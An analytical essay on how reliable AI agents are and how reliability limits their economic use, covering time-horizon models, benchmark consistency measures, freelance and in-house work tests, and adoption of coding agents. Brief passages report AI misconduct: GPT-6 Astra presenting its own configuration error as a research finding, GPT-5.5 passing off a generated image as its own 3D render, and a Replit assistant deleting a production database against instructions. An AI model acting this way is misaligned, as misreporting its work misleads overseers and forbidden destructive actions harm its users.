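Success halves with every additional ln(2)/h minutes, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from it:

T_p = T_50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so running an agent with a one-day horizon twice doesn't give it a two-day horizon.

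Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one parameter fewer. The fit also suggested that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes, since the curve assumes that failing any part of a task fails the whole. People seemed to do better. About half of METR's human testers succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% succeeded at 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would give 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, an arithmetic error that understates the contrast.) He warned that the human figures might mislead because they mix people of different ability.

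### The February 2026 correction

Nine months later Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest in survival analysis:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k), which gives T_p = T_50 × (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/k).

Here λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and k determines how the hazard changes during the task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's original. If k is above 1, the hazard rises over time, like that of an ageing machine, and if k is below 1, it falls. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, with little sign of change as models improved. The human value was about 0.37. Better models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower throughout the task.

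The table compares agents with the same 50% horizon. Among them, a lower k means a higher success rate on long tasks and a lower one on short tasks.

| Length of task, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Success with constant hazard | Success with k = 0.6 | Success with k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

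The success rates predicted by the constant-hazard curve are too low for month-long projects and too high for small chores. The error on small chores probably matters more for the backlog, because a firm that wants to stop checking an agent's work needs high success rates, which the agent achieves only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

METR's measured 80% horizons fit the correction. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, and with a k of 0.6 it should be 15%. The measured ratio was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18% for GPT-5. But this is weak evidence, since METR takes both horizons from its own fitted curve, a log-logistic. The log-logistic fits the data very slightly better than the Weibull, but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data,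 but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

### From 27 hours to 84 seconds

The calculation below applies both of Ord's curves to METR's November figure, a 50% horizon of 27 hours. It is only an illustration, because Hamilton estimated k from earlier models on an older set of tasks.

| Success rate required | Longest task with constant hazard | Longest task with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
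| 32% | 44 hours | 62 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |

The 32% row is the threshold for assistance in the earlier example, where each check costs $30. At that threshold, the model would be worth using on tasks that take a person a full working week. If the same firm wanted to stop checking and needed 99% success, it could hand over tasks of at most 23 minutes, and perhaps only tasks of about a minute. The same model can therefore have a large backlog for assistance and a small one for automation at the same time.

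The 84 seconds is not a reliable estimate. With k at 0.37 and a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, the same formula gives people a 99% horizon of about six hundredths of a second. Either people fail METR's short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, or the Weibull curve is badly wrong for very short tasks. The models' true 99% horizon could well be closer to 23 minutes, or even longer.

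Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. A forum post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's figures are about ten times too long. It reasons that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and that the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the post's method gives about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. Someone from METR replied that its curve already reflects the hard tasks because it is fitted to attempts at all the tasks, and the post's author admitted misdescribing METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Because careful analysts' estimates differ by more than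 a factor of ten at 80%, any figure for 99% deserves little confidence.

### Early failures and late ones

If the hazard falls over the course of a task, so that agents mostly fail early, a firm should check the work soon after it starts and then leave a promising run alone. If the hazard rises, the firm should break up long jobs or check them near the end.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a firm can't use METR's success curves to decide which to do. The curves compare different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling hazard even when the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, the agent would then complete 7% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 29%, nearly all of them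 from the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate hard tasks from bad luck. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, he found no evidence that hazards fall within a task, and some evidence that they rise for the strongest models. That reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, so Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task stopped there, but in only 573 when it continued to step 48. A second open model showed an even larger drop with longer chains. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused much of the drop in accuracy.

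Two other studies report rising hazards, though not very convincingly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the hazard accelerates and that agents choosing their own steps can collapse within sixteen steps. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers ten models and 23,392 attempts, concludes that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict. For one model, Qwen3 30B, a constant rate predicted 33% success on long tasks, and the model achieved 22%. But average success across all ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on tasks about four times as long, whereas a constant hazard would have lowered it to 34%. Averaging over stronger and weaker models explains part of that gap. Average success then stayed at about 52% on the longest tasks.

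The Weibull curve may therefore describe how success varies from short tasks to long ones without describing what happens within any of them. That variation is what a firm needs to know when choosing which tasks to delegate, but Zhao's experiment is more useful for designing a workflow. When he gave the model the correct value at step 24 and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. Splitting a job helps, provided that someone or something can verify the result of each part before the next begins.

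### The march of nines

Driverless cars worked in demonstrations long before anyone could depend on them. Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team for Tesla's Autopilot from 2017 to 2022, took a flawless ride in one of Google's driverless cars around 2014, years before the public could hail one. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, he described the work of making such a technology reliable as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and in his experience each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He estimated that his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla.

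On Ord's curves, the horizon doubles at the same pace at every success rate, so one can calculate how long the 99% horizon will take to reach the length of today's 50% horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it takes about 22 months if the hazard is constant and about 37 months if k is 0.6. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) adds about 12 months on the first curve and 20 on the second. Ord's estimate for a 99% horizon was about four years, based on the seven-month doubling time of 2025, so faster progress has roughly halved the wait.

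These waits assume that developers keep training better models at the present pace. A frozen model would not improve, so its users would have to get the extra reliability by voting across several attempts, checking the output or choosing easier tasks. This is the best argument for attributing the value of long unchecked tasks to future models. Once a model can do a week's work half the time, either curve implies several more doublings before anyone can count on it to get that work done.

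The comparison with cars exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a firm can throw away a bad draft but a driver can't undo a collision. Carmakers also sold driver assistance to millions of people while full automation was still out of reach, and language models could spread in the same way.

### One weak step

A model's mistake can also spoil work that other people did well. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model the qualities of the steps multiply. If q_i is the share of a product's potential value that survives step i, then output is proportional to

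q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n.

Suppose a product would be worth $10,000 if made perfectly, and ten people each do one step at 99% quality. The product is then worth about $9,040. If the firm gives one step to a model that works at 90%, the value falls by $822, however little the firm used to pay for that step. Now suppose the other nine people work at only 80%. The same replacement lowers the value by only $121, because the product was already worth much less. A model that is good enough for a mediocre firm can therefore be too unreliable for an excellent one, even if both pay the same wages and buy the same software.

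In *O-Ring Automation*, the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that a worker who hands some steps to a machine has more time for the rest and can do them better. Whether automating one step is profitable therefore depends on which other steps the firm automates. A firm may be right to reject a model for each step on its own and still gain by automating several together, so adoption can jump suddenly even if the model improves smoothly. Trials that test one step at a time would miss those gains and make the usable backlog look smaller than it is.

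Multiplying the success rates of each step is the right way to estimate reliability for a rocket or a merger contract, where a flaw in one part can make the whole thing fail. It underestimates reliability for a market report, which is still usable with one clumsy paragraph, and for any process in which the next person notices and fixes the fault.

### Tidy tasks and second chances

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, with success criteria that a program can check, but most jobs aren't like that. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's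 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times also come from people new to the project, so an employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

Time horizons also vary between kinds of work, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across the economy. In some fields, task length may not be the right measure of difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded benchmarks from its main analysis if doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for most models, because the time a task takes humans was then too weak a guide to its difficulty.

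Other features of the measurements make them too pessimistic for some uses. A model can succeed consistently on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm whose regular work falls in the first group could rely on the model for much longer tasks than the model's 99% horizon suggests. To find out, the firm would have to test the model on its own work more than six times, because even a model with a 61% success rate will succeed six times in a row about one time in twenty.

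Recovery from mistakes can affect the success rate even more. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, it gets through 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%. METR's agents can already run their code and fix what breaks, so the measured horizons include some recovery. A firm can improve recovery further without a new model by giving the agent better tests or a person to consult when it gets stuck.

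Finally, a large amount of work can consist of many short tasks. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the model would succeed on 97% of one-hour tasks under a constant hazard and 91% with k at 0.6. Both rates are above the 90.2% that automation needed when an error cost $1,000, but well below the 99.02% it needed when an error cost $10,000.

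## What tests of current agents show about reliability

A firm that wants to stop checking an agent's work needs to know how predictable its failures are, as well as how often they happen. Suppose two agents each handle 80% of refund requests correctly. One fails only on group bookings, but on all of them, and they make up a fifth of the requests, so staff can handle those themselves. The other fails at random on a fifth of requests, so staff have to check everything.

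*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to certify machines, and turns them into twelve measurements of agent reliability. The Princeton team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, whose joint essay on AI as a normal technology predicts slow adoption.

| Property | Meaning | Test | Change in newer models |
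|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets the same result when it repeats a task | Five runs of each task | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Success holds up when conditions change | Reworded requests, failing tools, new data formats | Already high for tools and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence shows when it is likely to fail | The agent rates its own confidence after each task | Better on average, little better at singling out failures |
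| Safety | Failures do limited damage | Another model looks for broken rules and grades the harm | Fewer violations |

### The Princeton results

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps, and the researchers used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or pay refunds. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

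Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the randomness in how a model picks its words, so that any variation came from sources such as small numerical differences on the servers. They also had GPT-4o reword each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

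It would be easy to read too much into that flat score, since the researchers designed it to be independent of accuracy. If s is the share of successful runs on a task, its consistency score is

(2s − 1)².

An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that fails all five times. An agent that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. If a model goes from always failing a task to solving it four times in five, its consistency therefore falls from 1 to 0.36, even though most users would welcome the change. Robustness is also a ratio. If a model's success rate doubles from 40% to 80%, and rewording costs it a tenth of its successes both times, its robustness stays the same, but it now handles 72% of reworded requests instead of 36%. The results mean that newer models fail less often, but their remaining failures are about as erratic as before.

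Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, improved in one aspect of predictability, calibration, although every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. A well-calibrated agent is right on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Another aspect is discrimination, which means that an agent reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

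On GAIA, models' confidence was only modestly good at separating their successes from their failures. It barely improved over time and got worse in some of the latest models. On τ-bench it improved, but it started so low that most models' confidence still gave no information about whether they had succeeded. This is a problem for any firm that wants to release an agent's safer answers without review. But the study used each agent's confidence in its own work, and a firm could instead use a separate scorer and test it on graded examples.

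Rabanser and colleagues cite Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The answer contained no sign of uncertainty. A tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

Violations of the airline's rules became much rarer on τ-bench, and most of those that remained caused low or moderate harm. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a June 2026 essay by arachnemag that draws on the study, reports medium or severe violations in 6% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 12% for Claude Opus 4.7. At those rates, an airline that handled 1,000 such requests a day would have to find and correct 60 to 120 of these cases, which makes unchecked use hard to justify.

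Most agents coped surprisingly well with failed tools and rearranged data, at least of the kinds tested. Rewording the request hurt performance more, particularly on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a slight misreading does little harm to an airline agent, which has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent searching the open web may misread the task at the start and never recover. A company can standardise the prompts its own staff use, so this weakness matters less for internal work than for a service open to the public.

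Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The proposed explanation is that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so they vary more from run to run. Agents tended to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. On GAIA, the cost of a task also varied a good deal.

Voting across repeated runs can remove an agent's erratic failures, but not its consistent ones. The low consistency scores are a problem for a firm that runs an agent once and acts on the result, but they also suggest that some of the missing reliability can be recovered without a better model. An airline that used voting would have to hold each refund until the vote was complete.

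### Succeeding every time

The standard measure of consistency on benchmarks is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of k attempts at the same task. Most published scores are pass@1, the chance of success on a single attempt. If an agent has an 80% chance each time and the attempts are independent, its pass^4 is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%.

The agent has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, a measure known as pass@4. A programmer who can test four versions and keep the best one has close to that chance of success. If four customers bring a bank's agent the same request, the agent has to handle all four correctly, and the chance of that is 41%.

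A benchmark averages pass@1 and pass^k over many tasks. If the average pass@1 is p, the average pass^k can range from p^k, when all the tasks are equally hard, to p, when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and never on the others. The gap between the two scores therefore shows how evenly the failures are spread across tasks.

τ-bench Banking, a newer test in which an agent has to find its way through 698 documents about a bank's products, is a good example. GPT-5.5 had a pass@1 of about 37% and a pass^4 of about 21%, according to arachnemag. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^4 would have been only 2%. A model that always succeeded on 21% of the tasks, and succeeded a fifth of the time on the rest, would produce both scores. So GPT-5.5 was poor at the job as a whole but probably dependable on a part of it, and a bank that could identify that part in advance could hand it over.

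The essay's figures for GPT-5.5 Pro look worse on TaxBench, which uses real tax questions and client documents, with a pass@1 of about 78% and a pass^5 of about 29%. But 29% is 78% raised to the fifth power, the lowest pass^5 possible with that average, and it would occur only if the model were equally likely to answer each question correctly. Real tax questions surely differ in difficulty. Someone may have calculated the 29% from the average instead of counting repeated successes, in which case the model was probably more consistent than that.

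Newer models score much higher on professional work, though on different tests. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take people several hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%, followed by Opus 5.5 with 73.5% and Fable 5.1 with 68.6%, each with a margin of error of about five points. If 75.5% is the average chance of completing a task, Sonnet's pass^4, the chance that it completes a task in all four of four attempts, could be anywhere from 32% to 75.5%. A law firm could learn which three-quarters of the work to delegate if Sonnet always succeeded on the same tasks (75.5%), but it would have to review everything if Sonnet were equally likely to fail on any task (32%).

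### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do work that someone would pay for, which a benchmark score does not show. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, audio editing and data analysis. They had taken a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with averages of 28.9 hours and $633. Each agent received the original brief and files. Three evaluators then compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

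In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some submissions had more than one of these faults. Some videos were far too short, such as 8 seconds instead of the 8 minutes the client had asked for. The few successes were mainly sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts.

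By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. All three scores predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the progress came from a better setup. The agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. An existing model can use all of this without further training, so the old score of 2.5% understated what existing models could do. All three new models had the same setup, so it can't explain why Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8, though Fable 5's budget per project was also three times as large.

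A success rate of 15.8% is far too low for automation, but it is close to the threshold for assistance on expensive projects. Assistance saves money when the success rate exceeds the combined cost of the model and the check, divided by the cost of a person. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. If a check costs $10, a project at the average price of $633 needs a success rate of 25% if the agent spends its whole budget, and 13% if it spends half. A project at the median price of $200 needs 80% and 43% respectively, both far above 15.8%.

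The $10 figure is probably too low. The evaluators took about 11 minutes per project, but they had a finished professional version beside them, which a client would not have. However, a client could choose which kinds of project to send to the AI. Someone who needed sound effects could do much better than the average, while someone who needed a floor plan could do worse.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, which would be cheaper than human evaluators, and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed only 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects it accepted were ones people had rejected. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its own crude 3D model. To notice the substitution, a judge has to open the 3D model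 in the right program and inspect its geometry, and current agents are weak at using such software.

The length of a project did not predict success, so the time-horizon curves do not apply to this kind of work. The models can quickly write code that might take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe a tune that a person might transcribe in minutes. The index also leaves out jobs that require teamwork or conversations with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) therefore argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests would not show that AI could take over whole professions.

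### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested AI models on its own staff's work. In the first full round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call this "still a failed task" in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Epoch would have rejected every result or asked for revisions if a person had submitted it.

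Some of the mistakes would be hard to find without redoing the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do, and a manager who read only the write-up might well have believed it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task in the November round. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a firm choosing between them by benchmark would have missed a large difference in quality. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and preferred their own output to better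 work by people, which is another reason not to let a model approve its own work.

The result looks worse than it is for two reasons. First, meeting every requirement is a demanding standard that an employee's first draft may not meet either. Second, Epoch drops tasks once the models can do them, so the tasks that remain are mostly ones the models fail. It removed a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

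The chart task is an example of a reliability threshold. Epoch's staff knew the models well and had good reason to use them, and they began to hand over the charts when a model became good enough. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks, and think this explains why AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores. That fits Patel's view of slow adoption better than OpenAI's, at least for a small organisation without old software or managers resistant to change. But work that meets 82% of the requirements can still save time if finding and fixing the other 18% takes less effort than starting from scratch, and the scores don't measure that effort.

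### How people use agents

Firms that already run agents tend to supervise them closely. In a study of agents in everyday business use, Pan and colleagues found that 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 93% served people directly instead of passing their output to other software. arachnemag cites these February 2026 figures as a sign that organisations do not trust agents to work alone.

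Such caution makes sense because errors accumulate with every step. But some of these agents may stop after ten steps because the job is finished or requires a decision that a person should make. The study shows how firms deploy agents, but not how many firms could safely allow more steps.

Unreliability was also the worry users mentioned most often when Anthropic, with Claude's help, surveyed about 81,000 people around the world in December 2025. The category covered invented facts, fake citations and the burden of checking, which some felt defeated the purpose of using AI. That burden is v in the break-even formulas, and the survey suggests that many people run into it. The survey does not measure how often the models were wrong or how many people stopped using them as a result, and people who complain about errors may still be better off using AI.

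### Whether the gap will last

The essay in arachnemag goes further and forecasts that AI will remain too unreliable to replace most white-collar workers for the foreseeable future. It argues that scores have tended to rise by roughly the same amount each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor. The effective computing power behind AI has grown about 10,000-fold since 2022, but AI is still unreliable, and shortages of money and electricity may slow that growth. It also argues that much of the recent improvement has come from training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Most office work has no such answers, users disagree about what a good result looks like, and businesses keep changing their procedures after the model has learned them.

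As evidence, the essay lists ten benchmarks. One withholds information the agent needs and tests whether it notices and asks. When that benchmark first appeared, models given three attempts solved 75% to 89% of the tasks with complete information but only 4% to 24% without it. Another measures whether code is secure as well as functional. Fable 5, working in the coding tool Cursor, produced code that worked on 72.6% of the tasks but was secure on only 29%.

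These are serious weaknesses, and the second kind is especially harmful because a customer can see that code works but may not find out for months that it is unsafe. But most of the ten scores are average success rates on difficult tasks, so they measure capability rather than reliability. The same is true of the essay's evidence on trends, which compares slow gains on τ-bench Banking and on a test of factual accuracy with faster gains on a general index. It shows that models have improved more slowly at realistic office work than at examination questions. The essay relies on the Princeton study for evidence on whether models' consistency improves more slowly than their average success on the same tasks.

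After the US government suspended access to Fable 5, the June essay predicted that newer models would reach few users. By November, Anthropic was launching Fable 5.2 to the public. Mollick (2026) tried it before the launch and reported in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its weak spots were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He is an expert user who judged the results himself, so his verdict is weak evidence of how often the model would fail in an ordinary office. But it suggests that some of the failures the essay lists are already out of date.

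The Princeton study is a narrow basis for a long-range forecast. It covers two benchmarks, one of which has only 26 tasks, so a single task can change the score by almost four percentage points. It uses one set-up for each benchmark, and the researchers acknowledge that others could give quite different results. They have not yet tested the agents that programmers use, such as Claude Code and Codex. Flawed tests can also make agents look less reliable than they are. Removing the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks improved nearly every agent's measured predictability, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

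People are inconsistent too. A reader of the essay pointed out that the software industry already uses tests and reviews to catch human mistakes, and that different models could write, test and review one another's code in the same way. The comparison is fair, though nobody knows the pass^4 of an airline's human staff, who would surely answer some repeated requests differently. The proposal's weakness is that models often make the same mistakes and, as the freelance projects showed, can be poor judges of work that looks professional. The reader also suspected that so much checking would still cost too much.

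A deeper objection is that enough capability would make the distinction between capability and reliability moot, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but consider the point "practically vacuous", because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as the models improve.

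This reply works better for benchmarks than for jobs. Researchers can write harder tests, but that doesn't make a company's invoices harder to process. When the job stays the same, higher average accuracy raises the minimum possible consistency. An agent that averages 90% must have a pass^4 of at least 66%, and one that averages 99% must have at least 96%. Better models could therefore make one routine task after another dependable even while agents remain erratic on the newest benchmarks.

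However, high accuracy does not limit the damage from the failures that remain. An AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and the loss would have been the same no matter how many edits it had made correctly before.

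## Uses that reasoning models and coding agents made possible

If reliability thresholds hold back the use of AI, people should start giving a better model work soon after its release that they had withheld from earlier models they already had and knew how to use. If slow diffusion is the main obstacle, use should grow gradually, at a pace that has little to do with release dates.

If a new use appears soon after a model's release, that doesn't prove the model made it possible, because a new model tends to arrive with better software, lower prices and users with a few more months of practice. A model that is no longer being improved could still benefit from all of these. If these changes opened up the new uses, the older models had a larger backlog than the threshold view implies.

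### From suggested lines to whole tasks

The first popular AI coding tools worked like autocomplete. GitHub Copilot, which went on general sale in 2022, suggested the next line or few lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored them. Reading a line takes a second or two, so such a tool can be useful even if most of its suggestions are wrong.

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code starts from a task description, like a bug report. It finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the program's tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. Someone then has to review the whole change at once, and mistakes can build up over many steps. Suppose a fix takes 20 steps, any uncorrected mistake spoils it, and reviewing it takes half as long as writing it by hand. The agent is then worth using only if it succeeds a little more than 50% of the time.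 A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes only 36% of such fixes, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82%. A programmer who used the models only to suggest lines of code would barely notice the difference.

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in May. Programmers save their changes as "commits", and Claude Code normally signs the ones it makes, so outsiders can count them on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. According to AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026), it made 180,000 public commits in the week of 29 September 2025, about 0.7% of the total. The weekly count then doubled about every six weeks, reaching 2.6 million, or 4.5% of the total, in the week of 16 March 2026.

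AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) examines pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) across a million repositories. The share with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, while the share of contributions that projects rejected fell. Anthropic put Claude Code's annualised revenue at more than $500 million in September 2025, $1 billion in December and over $2.5 billion in February 2026. Revenue at Cursor, a code editor built around AI, grew from about $100 million to $1 billion during 2025.

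The dates fit the threshold view fairly well. Claude Code had existed for seven months before it reached 0.7% of commits, so the software alone did not cause the surge. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the first day of that September count and Opus 4.5 two months later. METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at over five hours. But two weekly counts can't show whether use jumped after a release or grew steadily, and steady doubling could also come from programmers telling one another about a good tool. Anthropic also kept improving Claude Code during those months.

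Better evidence comes from programmers who had already used earlier models. From August 2025 METR ran a second experiment in which it paid open-source developers to do some of their tasks with AI and some without. METR (2026) reported that recruiting was difficult because a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them by hand. One developer from the first experiment, which used the tools of early 2025, was torn about returning because "I really like using AI". METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, but it attributes most of the reluctance to higher expectations of AI. The developers had changed what they were willing to delegate within about a year, whether or not they were right about the time they saved.

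Developers' growing skill with agents may explain some of that change. Some developers told METR that they now chose different kinds of task to suit the agents, and some worked on something else while an agent ran. Those habits take practice, and programmers could have kept developing them even if the models had not improved.

### Reasoning models and research reports

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so it can try an approach, notice a contradiction and start again. Developers train these models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward attempts that reach the right answer. OpenAI announced the first widely available reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school pupils, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Taking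 the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83%.

Few people need exam problems solved, but the same improvement helps with any job made up of many small inferences. Suppose a research report makes 40 factual claims. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each claim right, 13% of its reports will contain no errors. At 99%, 67% will. In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, which used a version of its o3 reasoning model to search the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then write a report with citations. The citations make it easier to check the claims that matter, but they don't help readers notice what the report left out.

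Google had launched a product with the same name two months earlier. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, and Google did not switch it to one until March 2025. So some of the advance came from software that lets a model search, read and search again, and developers could have built that software around an older model.

Most ChatGPT subscribers did not rush to use reasoning models. Altman said in August 2025 that only 7% of Plus subscribers had been using one on a given day, although their plan had included one for almost eleven months. Then OpenAI launched GPT-5, which decides for itself when to reason, and within days the figure was 24%. Among free users it went from under 1% to 7%. GPT-5 was a better model too, but that can't be the main reason for such a sudden change, because the subscribers had not decided to trust reasoning models more. The software had started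 choosing for them. This is good evidence for a backlog that a change of product could release, at least in the sense of low use. (It doesn't show how much the extra reasoning was worth to anyone.)

### Old ciphers

Breaking a historical cipher used to take a specialist and a lot of patience. The writer of one letter from the Thirty Years' War used up to eight symbols for E. According to Hiru News, deciphering it meant going back and forth between conventional codebreaking software and a researcher who knew old German.

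Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. In February 2026 he gave his readers a simple puzzle from a television series, which required factoring a long number and turning the exponents into letters, and noted on his blog that AI had failed to solve it (Cryptiana, 2026). He also wrote there that people had sent tens of thousands of supposed solutions to Jim Sanborn, who made Kryptos, the coded sculpture at the CIA's headquarters. "Meaningless" AI-generated attempts had sharply increased the number, and Sanborn began charging $50 to look at a solution.

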